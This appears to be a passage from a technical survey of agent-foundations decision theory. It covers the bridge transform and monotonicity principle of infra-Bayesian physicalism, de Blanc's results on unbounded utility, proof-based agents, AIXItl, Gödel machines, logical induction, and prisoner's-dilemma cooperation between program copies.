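In this theory, the world runs a computation if the physical facts leave only one possible result. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (2025) uses 7 × 9 as an example. If someone enters it into a working calculator, works it out in their head, or arranges 63 objects in a 7-by-9 grid, the physical facts leave only one possible answer.

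Kosoy and Appel's "bridge transform" turns this idea into a definition. It adds a set α to each pair of y and x, containing the computational universes that the physical facts leave open. The true y must be in α. If one replaces y with any other member of α and leaves x alone, the hypothesis must still allow the result. (The full definition applies this test to probability distributions.)

Suppose a program outputs 0 or 1, and the physical world consists of one lamp. The program outputs 0 and the lamp is dark.

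| Hypothesis | Is α = {0} allowed? | Is α = {0, 1} allowed? |
|---|---|---|
| The lamp is lit exactly when the output is 1 | yes | no |
| The lamp is dark whatever the output | yes | yes |

In the first row, replacing 0 with 1 would give an output of 1 with a dark lamp, which the hypothesis excludes. The world must therefore run the program. In the second row, the hypothesis allows the same replacement, so the world may or may not run the program.

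In an intermediate case, the lamp might be lit with probability 0.9 if the output is 1 and 0.3 if it is 0. The probability that the world does not run the program is then at most 1 − (0.9 − 0.3) = 0.4.

#### Loss over computations

The agent's loss depends on y and α but not on x, so the same loss function works with every theory of physics. For an agent that wants diamonds, the designer chooses a theory in which diamonds have a clear definition, perhaps in terms of molecular structure. A history with diamonds counts as real if the physical world runs the computation that simulates it. This replaces the fixed decoder in Kosoy's earlier metric. Kosoy and Appel work out the details for the Game of Life but leave physical theories that include random events as an open problem.

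For a selfish agent, the relevant computation is its own program, run on histories of actions and observations. Each history on which the world runs the program is some copy's experience. Kosoy and Appel's loss function counts only the best-off copy, and it scores a history that ends early as if the worst possible continuation had followed.

A policy binds the agent only on histories it really experiences, meaning those where the world has also run the agent's program on every earlier part of the history. By contrast, Dai's agent is also responsible for what it does in a simulation with false memories. Kosoy and Appel consider this unfair, because an agent that cannot trust its memories cannot learn.

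The theory also agrees with the ordinary one where an interface exists, as long as no computer in the world simulates the agent on histories that don't happen. Each policy then has the same loss in both theories.

One possible objection is that the result depends on what the agent believes. If a hypothesis includes a mathematical fact, the transform always counts that fact as settled by the physical world. Kosoy and Appel reply that an agent which has learned the hypothesis is itself part of the physical world, so the world now contains a record of the fact. They have not formalized this reply.

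#### The monotonicity principle

The second row of the lamp table shows the theory's most criticized feature. The transform never rules out that the world runs a program, since some finer physical detail might depend on it. Suppose the loss is 5 if the world runs a certain program and 0 if it doesn't. The agent assumes the worst case the transform allows, so it expects a loss of 5 either way and gains nothing by preventing the program from running. Kosoy and Appel therefore require that running more computations never increases the loss. They call this the monotonicity principle.

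Kosoy gives the example of an agent that cares only about being in a red room and being in a green room. Under the monotonicity principle, having neither experience must be the worst case and having both the best, however unpleasant the green room is. For a selfish agent, death is always the worst outcome and additional copies of itself never do harm. For other agents, nothing is worse than the destruction of everything they care about. *Infra-Bayesianism naturally leads to the monotonicity principle* objects that this contradicts the intuition that creating suffering people is bad, but also argues that, under some reasonable further assumptions, the principle follows from infra-Bayesianism itself, even without physicalism.

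Kosoy and Appel offer several replies. They find it most plausible that perfect physicalists must obey the principle but humans are not perfect physicalists. This may explain why people disagree with the principle, but it doesn't help a designer who wants to give an agent human preferences. Another reply is that no agent can be sure death is the end, so an agent that prefers death to some kinds of life may be giving weight to an afterlife.

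They also suggest that the practical harm may be small, since an AI would rarely have to choose between destroying everything and something even worse. But they note an exception for an AI that serves several users. It might create a separate world for each, and Alice's world might contain atrocities against Bob. In a later review of the post, Kosoy still considered monotonicity the strongest objection to the theory.

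*Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* presents a solution it credits to Kosoy, the "conservative" bridge transform. It starts from the largest allowed sets α, which amounts to assuming the world runs no more than the hypothesis requires. For the lamp that is always dark, only {0, 1} remains, so the world does not run the program. The agent can now prefer worlds in which certain computations don't happen, and a selfish agent can use rules other than judging a world by its best-off copy.

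Kosoy and Appel considered a similar change in 2021 and expected it to interfere with learning. The 2025 post confirms that the change has a drawback. While the agent knows nothing about a program's output, the conservative transform rules out the possibility that the world runs the program. If the agent then learns that the output is 0, the transform implies that the world does run it. Learning more should only eliminate possibilities, but here it adds one that had been ruled out. According to the post, the biggest remaining gap is the lack of a learning theory, since nobody has yet proved how well physicalist agents can learn.

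### Unbounded utility

Every proposal also has to limit how large utilities can get. Suppose u(p) is the number of happy people in program p's universe. A 1,000-bit program might produce a universe with 2^1,024 happy people, which would contribute 2^24, or about 17 million, to V. Since 1,024 is 2^10, changing the 10 to 20 takes only a few more bits but gives 2^1,048,576 people and a contribution of more than 2^1,000,000. The terms of the sum grow without limit, so the sum has no finite value.

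Peter de Blanc, a mathematician, proved a much more general result. De Blanc (2007), in *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions*, considers an agent that has tested an unknown function on some inputs and gives positive probability to every computable function that fits the results. He assumes that a program can compute a positive lower bound on these probabilities. The utility of an output must be at least as large, ignoring its sign, as some unbounded function that a program can compute. The expected utility of trying a new input is then undefined. The proof has four steps:

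1. List all programs, and let B(n) be the largest output that any of the first n programs gives on the new input, ignoring programs that never stop.
2. B exceeds every computable function infinitely often. Otherwise, adding a constant to some computable function would give a computable F that is always greater than B. By quining, a program could find its own position p in the list and output F(p). But B(p) is at least as large as that output, which is a contradiction.
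3. For each program that outputs a huge number, there is a function that fits all the test results and returns something with at least that much utility, positive or negative, on the new input. A program can find such a return value by searching.
4. These functions become less probable further down the list, but only at a rate that a program can bound. B exceeds that bound infinitely often, so infinitely many functions have a probability times utility of at least 1, ignoring the sign.

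The sum does not converge because its terms do not shrink towards zero. Penalizing long programs more heavily does not help if the penalty is computable, and neither does using a utility that grows very slowly. A computable utility function must be bounded for its expected value to always be well defined.

*Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI* (de Blanc, 2009) extends the result to agents that act repeatedly and whose utility is a function of their percepts. De Blanc notes that the theorem does not cover utility that depends on anything else, as u does. The same kind of argument applies to V if a short program can search for a universe with a utility of at least M and then run it, provided the search does not lower the utility. These programs need not contain the agent. If no utility is negative, V is then infinite whatever the agent does. Every action implies V ≥ b for every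 b, so the agent cannot use lower bounds to choose between actions.

De Blanc suggests considering fewer environments or using an uncomputable utility function, such as the Kolmogorov complexity of the percepts, which is unbounded but has a finite expected value. He thinks bounding the utility may be the simplest solution.

A bound changes what the agent prefers. Suppose the utility of n happy lives is n/(n + 1,000,000), which is always below 1. A billion lives then have a utility of about 0.999001, so the agent would choose a certain billion over a gamble with a 99.9% chance of any larger number and a 0.1% chance of none. A designer who considers every life equally valuable would reject this choice. The constant of 1,000,000 is also arbitrary. The agent values additional lives almost equally when n is far below it, but hardly values them when n is far above it.

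Unbounded utility has strange consequences too, even when the expected values exist. *Expected Qualitative Utility Maximization* summarizes Robert Aumann's argument that, if utility is unbounded, then for any nonzero probability, however small, some prize would be good enough that a person should give up a long and happy life for that chance of winning it, even if losing meant something far worse. Many people would find this harder to accept than a limit on how much extra lives can matter.

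### Programs that never halt

Some programs never stop, so their execution histories are infinite. One such program might simulate a universe that never ends, while another might get stuck in a loop between two simulated seconds. No algorithm can always tell these cases apart, but u must assign a number to both.

De Blanc (2009) defines a utility function on infinite sequences as computable if a program can calculate a lower and an upper bound on the utility from each finite beginning of a sequence, and both bounds approach the true value as the beginning gets longer. Discounting achieves this. For example, if a good event at step t adds 2^(−t) to the utility, then everything after the first ten steps can add at most 1/1,024.

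But a program's steps are not moments in its universe, so discounting by step can assign different utilities to programs that compute the same universe. Suppose a diamond forms at step 3 of a program and adds 1/8 to its utility. Another program computes the same universe but waits one step before each real one, so the diamond forms at step 6 and adds only 1/64. Discounting by simulated seconds would treat the programs alike, but the designer would need to find a way to measure simulated time in every program. If a program got stuck before the next simulated second, the upper bound on its utility would never come down.

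In infra-Bayesian physicalism, every computational universe includes an output for every program, even one that never stops. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* interprets that output as what the program would return if it stopped, a claim that no physical event can contradict. This interpretation makes the extra outputs harmless, but it does not assign a value to a universe that never ends. Kosoy and Appel's 2021 theory assumes a finite time horizon.

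Demski's agent needs only lower bounds, which makes some utilities easier to handle. If good events add to utility and nothing subtracts from it, the agent can follow a program for a finite number of steps and prove a bound that no later event can lower, even if the program then gets stuck. Suppose instead that u is 1 if a certain disaster never happens and 0 if it does. No finite run can show that u is 1, and the agent's theory cannot prove every true statement that a disaster never happens. Some safe universes would then add nothing to the agent's proven bound. Discounting reduces this problem too. If a disaster at step t lowers utility by only 2^(−t), a universe that has been safe for ten steps can lose at most 1/1,024 afterwards.

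## Searching for proofs of lower bounds on expected utility

If every utility lies between 0 and 1, the sum V converges to a finite number. An agent that copied Slepnev's 2010 method would look for proofs that each action implies an exact value of V. It would rarely find one, because V has a term for every program and an exact value must account for all of them. Suppose u(p) is 1 if a diamond ever forms in program p and 0 otherwise. A computer can approach V from below by running more and more programs and adding the weight of each one that produces a diamond. It cannot determine how much weight is still missing, since a program without diamonds so far may produce one later. The best-known sum of this kind is the probability that a randomly chosen program halts. The mathematician Gregory Chaitin proved that a sound theory can determine only finitely many binary digits of that probability.

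A lower bound requires proving much less. Utilities are never negative, so leaving programs out can't increase the sum, and a proof about only two or three programs gives a valid bound.

Rounding the bounds to hundredths would give the finite list of outcomes that Slepnev's later method needs, but the agent would still not know when to stop searching. In Slepnev's examples, the outcomes are simple combinations of the action sentences, and a mechanical procedure can determine which implications about them have proofs. V is not such a combination, so without a halting oracle, an agent that has found no proof of a bound cannot tell whether none exists or it should keep looking. Demski therefore gives the search a fixed amount of time.

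### The algorithm and its guarantee

The agent works as follows:

1. For a fixed number of steps, it generates proofs and checks them.
2. Whenever a proof ends in "agent() = a implies V ≥ b", it stores b for action a, unless it has already stored a higher number for a.
3. When the time is up, it returns the action with the highest stored number and breaks ties by a fixed order.

The agent stores a proven bound for each action. Every bound starts at 0, which needs no search. The search limit should count steps of the agent's own program instead of seconds. Otherwise, a copy on a slower computer would find fewer proofs and might return a different action.

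Suppose the agent returns action a, for which it proved a bound of b. As with Slepnev's agent, returning a makes the premise of the implication behind that bound true, so if the theory is sound, V is at least b. Since b is the highest number the agent stored, V is also at least as high as every bound it found for the other actions.

Consistency would not be enough for this guarantee. For example, a program might respond to action 1 by searching for a contradiction in Peano arithmetic and making a diamond if it finds one. Peano arithmetic with the added axiom "Peano arithmetic is inconsistent" is a consistent theory, and it proves that action 1 leads to a diamond. An agent that used this theory could choose action 1 to get a diamond, even though the program will never make one.

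### An example with three programs

Three programs have most of the weight:

- p1 has weight 1/2 and utility 0.6 whatever the agent does.
- p2 has weight 1/4 and utility 1 if the agent takes action 1, otherwise 0.
- p3 has weight 1/8 and utility 1 if the agent takes action 2, otherwise 0.

The remaining programs have a total weight of at most 1/8. The agent proves nothing about them, so they add 0 to its bounds.

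The proofs about p2 and p3 are short. If agent() = 1, then p2 contributes 1/4 · 1 = 0.25 to V, and no other term is negative, so V ≥ 0.25. Similarly, action 2 implies V ≥ 0.125. Working out p1's utility takes the agent longer, but then p1 adds 1/2 · 0.6 = 0.3 to both bounds.

The agent may run out of time between these two additions. A search that builds each proof from scratch must repeat the argument about p1 in the proof for each action. If the argument about p2 is a few lines longer than the one about p3, the search reaches the combined proof for action 1 later, and the agent may run out of time before finding it. The last column of the table shows the range in which V must lie, given that the remaining programs can add anything from 0 to 0.125.

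| Time limit | Bound for action 1 | Bound for action 2 | Action taken | Range of V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 0.25 | 0.125 | 1 | 0.55 to 0.675 |
| Medium | 0.25 | 0.425 | 2 | 0.425 to 0.55 |
| Long | 0.55 | 0.425 | 1 | 0.55 to 0.675 |

With the medium limit, the agent takes action 2 and gets the 0.425 it proved, but it passes over an action that would have brought at least 0.55. The guarantee holds in every row, including this one, so it does not ensure that the agent takes the best action. More searching does not always help either. The winning bound rises from row to row, but the agent does no better with the medium limit than with the short one, and usually does worse.

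A designer could fix this case by letting the agent store what it has proved about p1 and add 0.3 to both bounds at once. But if p1 reached the same utility by a much longer calculation after action 1, one proof would no longer cover both actions, and the agent would make the same mistake.

The agent makes these mistakes because it counts everything unproved as 0, the worst possible utility. This favors actions whose consequences are easy to analyze. A longer time limit makes the mistakes rarer, but for any limit, some programs have calculations that take longer.

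### AIXItl

Hutter had already used proofs of lower bounds in AIXItl, his computable version of AIXI. A program can approximate AIXI's highest achievable expected reward from below but not compute it, and the same is true of V. Hutter first considered running AIXI's full calculation with a prior restricted to environments that a program can compute quickly. He rejected the idea because the resulting agent would only be sure to beat agents that use the same brute-force method, and a brute-force chess player with a reasonable amount of time plays very badly.

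AIXItl instead runs many decision programs in each cycle. Each program reads the history so far and prints an action and a rating, which estimates how much reward the program would collect from then on. AIXItl takes the action with the highest rating. A program could be chosen every time by printing an enormous rating, so Hutter admits only programs with a proof that, for every possible history, the rating is no higher than the expected reward, under the universal prior, of following that program to the end.

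The agent limits the length of a program to l, its running time per cycle to t, and the length of a proof to l_P.

1. Before the first cycle, AIXItl checks every string of l_P bits and keeps each program that one of these strings proves never to overrate itself.
2. It discards programs longer than l bits.
3. In each cycle, it runs every remaining program for at most t steps. A program that doesn't finish gets a rating of 0 and an arbitrary action.
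4. It takes the action of the program with the highest rating, receives the next percept and returns to step 3.

The setup takes on the order of l_P² · 2^(l_P) steps, and each cycle takes on the order of 2^l · t. With proofs of 100 bits (l_P), programs of 50 bits (l) and a million steps per program (t), the setup takes about 10^34 steps and each cycle about 10^21. Realistic proofs would be much longer than 100 bits, since each has to include the program it is about.

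Hutter proves that AIXItl's winning rating is always at least as high as that of any program within the three limits. This result compares ratings, not rewards. A program that chooses excellent actions but cannot justify a high rating will lose to a mediocre program that can, just as action 1 loses with the medium time limit. Hutter doubts that a sophisticated program could find good actions without some process of justification, but he concedes that this process may not translate into a good estimate of expected reward in a reasonable time.

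A rating also depends on the assumption that the same program stays in control, but AIXItl can switch programs in every cycle. Hutter notes that the new program must then continue a strategy it did not start, which can be as hard as taking over someone else's chess game. A program could also rate itself at 10 in one cycle and at 0 in the next without overrating itself. AIXItl might then switch to a program rated at 1 and never receive the 10. Demski's guarantee avoids these problems because V already includes what the agent's program does at other times and places.

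In return, AIXItl avoids the source of spurious proofs. Its environments take actions as input, so every decision program has a definite expected reward, whether or not AIXItl follows it. The proofs therefore need no false premises about what AIXItl will do. But AIXItl keeps AIXI's interface, so it makes the same errors as AIXI about copies of itself.

### The Gödel machine

AIXItl can never change the routine that searches for proofs. In *Gödel Machines* (2003), the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a machine that can rewrite all of its software, including its proof searcher. It starts with a program for acting in the world, which need not be very good, and a proof searcher that runs alongside it. Its axioms describe its hardware, its initial software, whatever is known about the environment, and its goal. The goal is usually to maximize the expected sum of rewards over the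 rest of the machine's life, so time spent computing can reduce the expected reward.

The searcher looks for a replacement program, called switchprog, together with a proof of this theorem:

$$u[s(t_1)\oplus(\text{switchbit}(t_1)=1),\,Env(t_1)]\;>\;u[s(t_1)\oplus(\text{switchbit}(t_1)=0),\,Env(t_1)]$$

Here s is the machine's internal state, Env is the state of its environment and t₁ is a time in the near future. The symbol ⊕ sets one bit of the state, the switchbit, to the value shown and leaves everything else unchanged. If the bit is 1, switchprog takes over at t₁; otherwise the machine continues with its present software. The machine switches once the searcher has proved that switching has the higher expected utility.

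Schmidhuber argues that the machine will not accept a small improvement when it would do better to wait for a larger one. Continuing with the present software includes continuing to search, so the right-hand side already counts any better replacement that the machine would find later. If waiting were better, the theorem would be false and sound axioms could not prove it, though Schmidhuber assumes only that the axioms are consistent. He calls a change justified by the theorem globally optimal, but the comparison covers only what the present software would go on to do. The machine ignores every improvement that it cannot prove useful, and if it never proves the theorem, it keeps its initial program throughout its lifetime.

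The machine only needs to prove which side of the inequality is larger, without calculating either. It may be easy to prove that doubling the speed of a subroutine is worth the time needed to install the change, whatever the total utility turns out to be. In another of Schmidhuber's examples, a machine begins by running AIXItl in an environment where pressing a lever always brings a reward. A short proof can show that the machine should interrupt AIXItl's enormous setup and start pressing the lever.

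This shortcut would help in the three-program example, where p1 contributes the same amount for both actions and would drop out of the comparison. But V is a single number, so the agent cannot simply compare V after action 1 with V after action 2. The Gödel machine can make its comparison because ⊕ changes one bit and holds the environment fixed. Like Drahflow's substitution, this comparison favors taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem, because it treats the contents of the opaque box as fixed.

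Löb's theorem limits what the machine can prove about future proof searchers. The most direct way to show that a new searcher would make only useful changes is to prove that everything its axioms prove is true. The machine cannot prove this in general if the new searcher shares its own axioms. It can still justify many changes, for example by showing that a faster subroutine gives the same results as the old one.

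Schmidhuber also improves on searching through all proofs in order of length. His searcher runs short programs that write proofs, and it divides its time among them according to a probability assigned to each. In phase i, a program with probability P gets 2^i · P steps, provided P is at least 2^(−i). A program with probability 1/1,024 gets one step in phase 10 and 1,024 steps in phase 20. A short program can write a very long proof if the proof is repetitive. This method would suit Demski's agent well, because many of its proofs would follow a world program step by step.

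### Weighting unproved assumptions

Counting unproved utility as 0 can lead to bad decisions even in simple choices. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) discusses an option whose reward is the 10^100th binary digit of π, which is 0 or 1 but probably too hard to compute. If the alternative is a certain reward of 0.1, an agent that relies on proofs takes it, because the agent can only prove a lower bound of 0 for the digit. Someone who cannot predict the digit would sensibly value it at about 0.5.

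An early proposal in the online discussion of agents like Slepnev's let the agent make assumptions. It would look for proofs that "X and agent() = a" implies a certain utility, where X is any unproved sentence. Shorter assumptions would get more weight, and the agent would add up the weighted utilities for each action to estimate that action's expected utility. For example, by assuming that the distant digit of π is 1, the agent could prove that the first option yields 1.

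Slepnev pointed out that X could be "false". This very short assumption implies every utility, so the agent could prove an arbitrarily high estimate for every action. Banning that one sentence would not help, because any contradiction has the same effect. Assuming that the agent takes a different action also has this effect, because it contradicts the other half of the premise.

One reply was to use a logic in which a contradiction does not imply everything. Another was to restrict the assumptions to the possible outputs of one function, so that the agent considers "fact() = 1" and "fact() = 0" but never "false". The agent would then need a probability for each output, and the proposal included no way to get these probabilities. A further objection was that an agent that ignores every assumption its search has not reached can end up arbitrarily far from the result of Bayesian reasoning.

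### Logical induction

Ordinary probability theory does not supply these probabilities either. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016), in *Logical Induction*, illustrate this with the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. If the claim is true, then 1 + 1 = 2 logically implies it. The laws of probability require a statement to be at least as probable as anything that implies it, so an ideal reasoner must be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2, even without having calculated it.

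Garrabrant and colleagues treat probabilities as prices in a market. Each sentence has a share that is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 40 cents means a probability of 40%. A slow process of deduction publishes more theorems each day. Traders are fast algorithms that compute what to buy and sell from past and present prices. A trader exploits the market if its possible losses stay below some fixed amount while its possible gains grow without limit, counting only outcomes that the published theorems have not ruled out. A logical inductor is a sequence of prices that no such trader can exploit.

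Suppose a program always returns an even number but takes very long to run. The sentences "its output on input n is even", for n = 1, 2, 3 and so on, are all theorems. If the market kept pricing new sentences at 90 cents, a trader could repeatedly buy a share, wait for the proof and collect $1. It would gain 10 cents each time and risk very little by holding only one unsettled share at a time. Since no trader can exploit a logical inductor, the prices of new sentences must approach $1, even though their proofs appear much later. By a similar argument, "the nth digit of π is a 7" gets a probability of about 10% for large n if no fast algorithm can predict the digits.

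The market can also set prices for sentences about its own prices. One such sentence is true exactly when its own price today is below 50 cents. If traders could buy whenever the price was below 50 cents and sell otherwise, no price would balance the market. Garrabrant and colleagues require each trader's orders to change continuously with the price, which guarantees that some price balances the market. They give an algorithm that finds such prices, but it is far too slow to use in practice. No program can calculate in advance how long the prices will take to become accurate.

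A logical inductor can estimate quantities as well as the probabilities of sentences, so an agent could choose the action with the highest expected V instead of the highest proven bound. In the three-program example with the medium time limit, the agent has proved p1's utility only for action 2. If it estimates p1's utility after action 1 as x, action 1 scores 0.25 + 0.5x and action 2 scores 0.425. The agent therefore takes action 1 if x is above 0.35, whereas the proof-based agent in effect sets x to 0 and takes action 2.

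### Using a logical inductor to make decisions

The estimates depend on what the agent believes about actions it does not take, and Garrabrant and colleagues have no guarantee that a logical inductor's beliefs about those actions are sensible. *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* shows how these beliefs can go wrong in the five-and-ten problem. Suppose one trader starts with most of the money in the market and bets that taking ten would pay very little. The bet is conditional, so the market cancels it if the agent takes five. The agent trusts the market price and takes five, so the trader loses nothing. The trader can make the same bet in the next round, and the agent may keep taking five forever.

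A possible remedy is to make the agent try every action with a small probability ε. The trader then loses money whenever the agent takes ten, and the agent learns to take ten except in a small fraction of rounds. The drawbacks are that some actions are disastrous even once and that the market cannot predict which rounds are experiments. Suppose taking ten earns more than taking five, but the agent gets a far larger reward if the market predicts that it will take five. The prediction is the same in experiments and in other rounds, so in every experiment ten looks better. The agent learns to take ten, the market learns to predict this, and the agent loses the large reward.

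A commenter on the post noted that the five-and-ten failure disappears if the market always assigns probability 1 to proved statements. The agent in that example can prove what each action pays. Logical induction is meant for harder problems, in which the agent lacks the computing power to find such proofs.

The post's second obstacle is that a logical inductor has no fixed prior from which an updateless agent could choose a policy. Once it has worked out a fact, it can no longer recover a sensible view of what it should do if the fact were false. An agent that chose policies for V would need such a view to weigh its actions on inputs it has not received.

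Later proposals tried to avoid experiments. Benson-Tilsen's *Training Garrabrant inductors to predict counterfactuals* gives each trader a possible action as input and rewards the traders for their predictions for the action the agent actually took. The agent then uses their predictions for every action it is considering. Benson-Tilsen expects the scheme to suffer from spurious counterfactuals, and it has no way to detect a trader that is accurate about actual actions but wrong about all others.

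*Asymptotic Decision Theory (Improved Writeup)* describes an agent with a finite list of models, each of which takes a way of choosing as input and returns a utility. The agent discards models that do not match the utility it receives and follows whichever remaining model predicts the highest utility. If that prediction is too high, the agent receives less than expected and soon discards the model. With infinitely many models, this can go on forever. For example, the agent may keep pressing a button that gives electric shocks, because there is always another model in which the rewards begin after one more shock. The post also reports a counterexample to a theorem about the method's performance and leaves a weaker version as an open conjecture. A further disadvantage for a design like Demski's is that the models specify where the agent's choice enters, which Demski wanted to avoid.

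Oesterheld and colleagues use track records instead of proofs. Their agent faces a sequence of decisions and considers hypotheses, each of which recommends an option and promises a reward between 0 and 1. The agent also estimates its own reward for each decision, and these estimates must not exceed its actual rewards on average in the long run. If a hypothesis keeps promising more than the agent's estimate, the agent must test it repeatedly. It may continue to reject the hypothesis only if the total shortfall between the promised rewards and those received in the tests keeps growing. AIXItl requires a proof that a program never overestimates its reward, whereas here a hypothesis only has to deliver the rewards it promises when the agent tests it.

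Suppose that in a repeated five-and-ten problem, taking five gives a reward of 0.5 and taking ten gives a reward of 1. The hypothesis "take ten and expect 1" is correct in every test, so the agent can reject it only finitely often. After the last rejection, the agent must estimate 1, and its average reward can match that estimate only if it takes ten in almost every round. Oesterheld and colleagues prove more generally that if some option always guarantees a reward of at least l, the agent learns to get at least l on average. The theory doesn't cover how quickly the agent learns or what to do in a choice it faces only once.

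The agent also has to learn its reward after each choice. Demski's agent has no reward channel, and V covers programs that this agent will never observe. It could check an earlier estimate of V only by computing further, which can raise a lower bound but will not in general give the exact value.

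## Programs provably equivalent to the agent

Demski's agent searches only for proofs that an action implies a lower bound on V. It has no routine that scans a program for copies of itself, and instead accounts for them by substitution within these proofs. If the agent's theory proves agent() = other(), the premise agent() = a gives other() = a in one step. A proof of a lower bound for a can then use the consequences of both equations.

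In Nesov's variant of Newcomb's problem, the world program calls agent1() to choose and agent2() to predict, and the agent knows its own code as agent(). The proof about taking only the opaque box runs as follows:

1. agent1() = agent() and agent2() = agent().
2. Suppose agent() = 1.
3. Then agent2() = 1, so the opaque box holds 1,000,000. Also agent1() = 1, so nobody takes the transparent box.
4. So world() = 1,000,000.

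The proof about taking both boxes also uses line 1. This is the only step that recognizes copies of the agent, and the agent would not need it if the world program called agent() by name.

A proof of line 1 can compare the programs' code instead of writing out complete runs of all three, which would be too long because each run contains an entire proof search. If agent2() is agent() with its variables renamed, Peano arithmetic can prove by induction that, after any number of steps, the two memories match apart from the names, so both programs stop at the same step with the same output. If agent2() runs the agent's code on an emulator of a different processor, the induction pairs each step of the agent with the group of emulator steps that reproduces it. The length of such a proof depends on the size of the programs and the translation between them, not on how long they run.

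A commenter on *What a reduction of “could” could look like* noted that a limited search may prove different things about two programs even if they always return the same value. The agent can therefore recognize one copy and miss another that behaves identically.

### The prisoner's dilemma against a twin

The following world program plays the prisoner's dilemma and returns the payoff of the player who runs agent(). C means cooperate and D means defect.

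```
world():
    if agent() = C and other() = C: return 2
    if agent() = C and other() = D: return 0
    if agent() = D and other() = C: return 3
    if agent() = D and other() = D: return 1
```

If the agent has proved agent() = other(), then assuming agent() = C leaves only the first line, so cooperating yields 2, and assuming agent() = D leaves only the last line, so defecting yields 1. Without that proof, cooperating could yield 2 or 0 and defecting could yield 3 or 1, so the agent can prove only that cooperating yields at least 0 and defecting at least 1.

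| What the theory proves about other() | Bound for C | Bound for D | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| It returns the same as agent() | 2 | 1 | cooperate |
| Nothing | 0 | 1 | defect |
| It returns the opposite of agent() | 0 | 3 | defect |

The last row shows that the method can use any provable link between the two outputs, so it can predict a program that always does the opposite of what the agent does as well as it can predict a copy.

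If other() is a copy of the agent but the agent has no proof of this, the copy has none either. Both defect and get 1. AIXI gets the same result because it treats its twin's move as independent of its own.

Many decision theorists consider defection rational even against a perfect copy. Soares and Fallenstein accept this only for someone who can rewrite one of the two programs after the copying and before the game. That person should make the program defect. The rewritten program is not equivalent to the other, so the proof that cooperating yields 2 no longer applies. Someone who writes the code that both players will run should make it cooperate, because any change affects both players.

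The argument for cooperating is much older than UDT. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) traces it to Anatol Rapoport in the 1960s and quotes a later version that compares the players to two good students who get the same answer to the same arithmetic problem. Douglas Hofstadter called this "superrationality" and thought it was enough for the players to know that they had similar abilities. Similarity is not enough for Demski's agent, which cooperates only on the basis of a theorem.

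### Adding up the effects of several copies

Under the universal prior, copies can appear in many programs at once. Suppose three of them matter, the agent receives no input, and each utility is the payoff of one particular copy. (Dividing all payoffs by 3 would keep utilities between 0 and 1 and change no decision.)

| Program | Weight | What happens in it | Contribution if C | Contribution if D |
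|---|---|---|---|---|
| p1 | 1/4 | two copies play each other | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| p2 | 1/8 | a copy plays a program that always cooperates | 0.25 | 0.375 |
| p3 | 1/16 | a copy plays a program that always defects | 0 | 0.0625 |
| Total | | | 0.75 | 0.6875 |

Defecting is better in p2 and p3, but the gain from cooperating in p1 outweighs the losses in the other two, so the agent cooperates everywhere. The premise agent() = C fixes the output of every copy, and the proof adds up the resulting gains and losses, so the agent chooses without first estimating which copy it "really" is.

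An unrecognized copy can reverse the decision. If the agent cannot prove that the second player in p1 is a copy, p1 contributes 0 to the bound for C but still 0.25 to the bound for D. The totals become 0.25 for C and 0.6875 for D, so the agent defects. If the agent instead missed the copy in p2, it would still cooperate. The utility in p2 is at least 2 in any case, so p2 would contribute 0.25 to both bounds, and the totals would be 0.75 for C and 0.5625 for D.

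### Copies that the agent cannot recognize

No algorithm can identify all the copies. For any program q, a program that runs q and then calls agent() returns the agent's output if and only if q stops. A general test for copies would therefore decide which programs stop, which no algorithm can do. This is a case of a theorem Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953. If a property depends only on what a program computes, and some programs have it while others don't, no algorithm can decide for every program whether it has that property.

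Proof search has the same limit. If a sound theory could prove every true statement that two programs are or are not equivalent, searching its proofs would decide equivalence, which no algorithm can do for all programs. Failing to find a proof therefore doesn't show that a program isn't a copy. The agent can miss copies, but if its theory is sound, it never mistakes a different program for a copy.

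If two programs take no input and both halt with the same output, the record of their runs proves that their outputs are equal, but this proof can be impractically long. Suppose other() first checks whether every even number from 4 to 10^100 is the sum of two primes, as Goldbach's conjecture claims. It then calls agent() if they all pass and returns D otherwise. If the conjecture is true, other() returns the same output as agent(). But nobody has proved the conjecture, and a proof that checks each number separately would need about 10^100 parts.

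Two programs that take inputs can be equivalent even if Peano arithmetic cannot prove it. Let other(x) return the same action as agent(x), except when x encodes a proof of a contradiction in Peano arithmetic, in which case it returns a different action. Peano arithmetic is consistent, so no such x exists and the programs agree on every input. If Peano arithmetic could prove this, it would prove its own consistency, which Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules out.

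For any particular x, Peano arithmetic can prove that x isn't such a proof, and therefore that other(x) = agent(x). If a world program runs other() on just one input, and the agent can work out which, it needs only this equation to treat other() as a copy of itself. Equivalence on every input is therefore sufficient for treating a program as a copy, but not necessary.

### The same code with a longer time limit

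Suppose short() and long() differ only in how many steps they may search. They are different programs and may choose differently, as the agent did with short and medium limits in the earlier three-program example.

To prove that long() matches it, short() would have to show that long()'s extra steps find no higher bound for another action. Those steps cover a vast number of proofs that short() does not have time to examine. It also cannot rule them out by appealing to the theory's consistency, because the theory cannot prove its own consistency.

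Two programs that differ in a single number can fail to cooperate, even though exact copies succeed. If long() has enough time to follow the whole run of short(), it can prove what short() returns. It then gets 2 for C and 3 for D if short() cooperates, or 0 for C and 1 for D if short() defects, so it defects either way. The bounds for short() are 0 for C and 1 for D, so it defects too, and each gets 1.

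### Copies that receive different inputs

Copies of the same function can return different actions if their inputs differ. A commenter on Nesov's post proposed passing each player an identifying number. Nesov found it unnatural to model different players with one program. However, he suggested that the agent could choose a program with parameters instead of a constant, which amounts to choosing a policy.

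Let the first player run agent(1) and the second run agent(2). The theory proves that both calls run the same function, but this doesn't imply that they return the same action. The agent has four policies to compare.

| agent(1) | agent(2) | First player's payoff | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | C | 2 | 2 |
| C | D | 0 | 1.5 |
| D | C | 3 | 1.5 |
| D | D | 1 | 1 |

If u is the average payoff, the agent cooperates on both inputs. If u is the first player's payoff, it defects on input 1 and cooperates on input 2, and the second copy gets nothing. This is the right policy for that utility function, because both copies run the same code and so maximize the same u.

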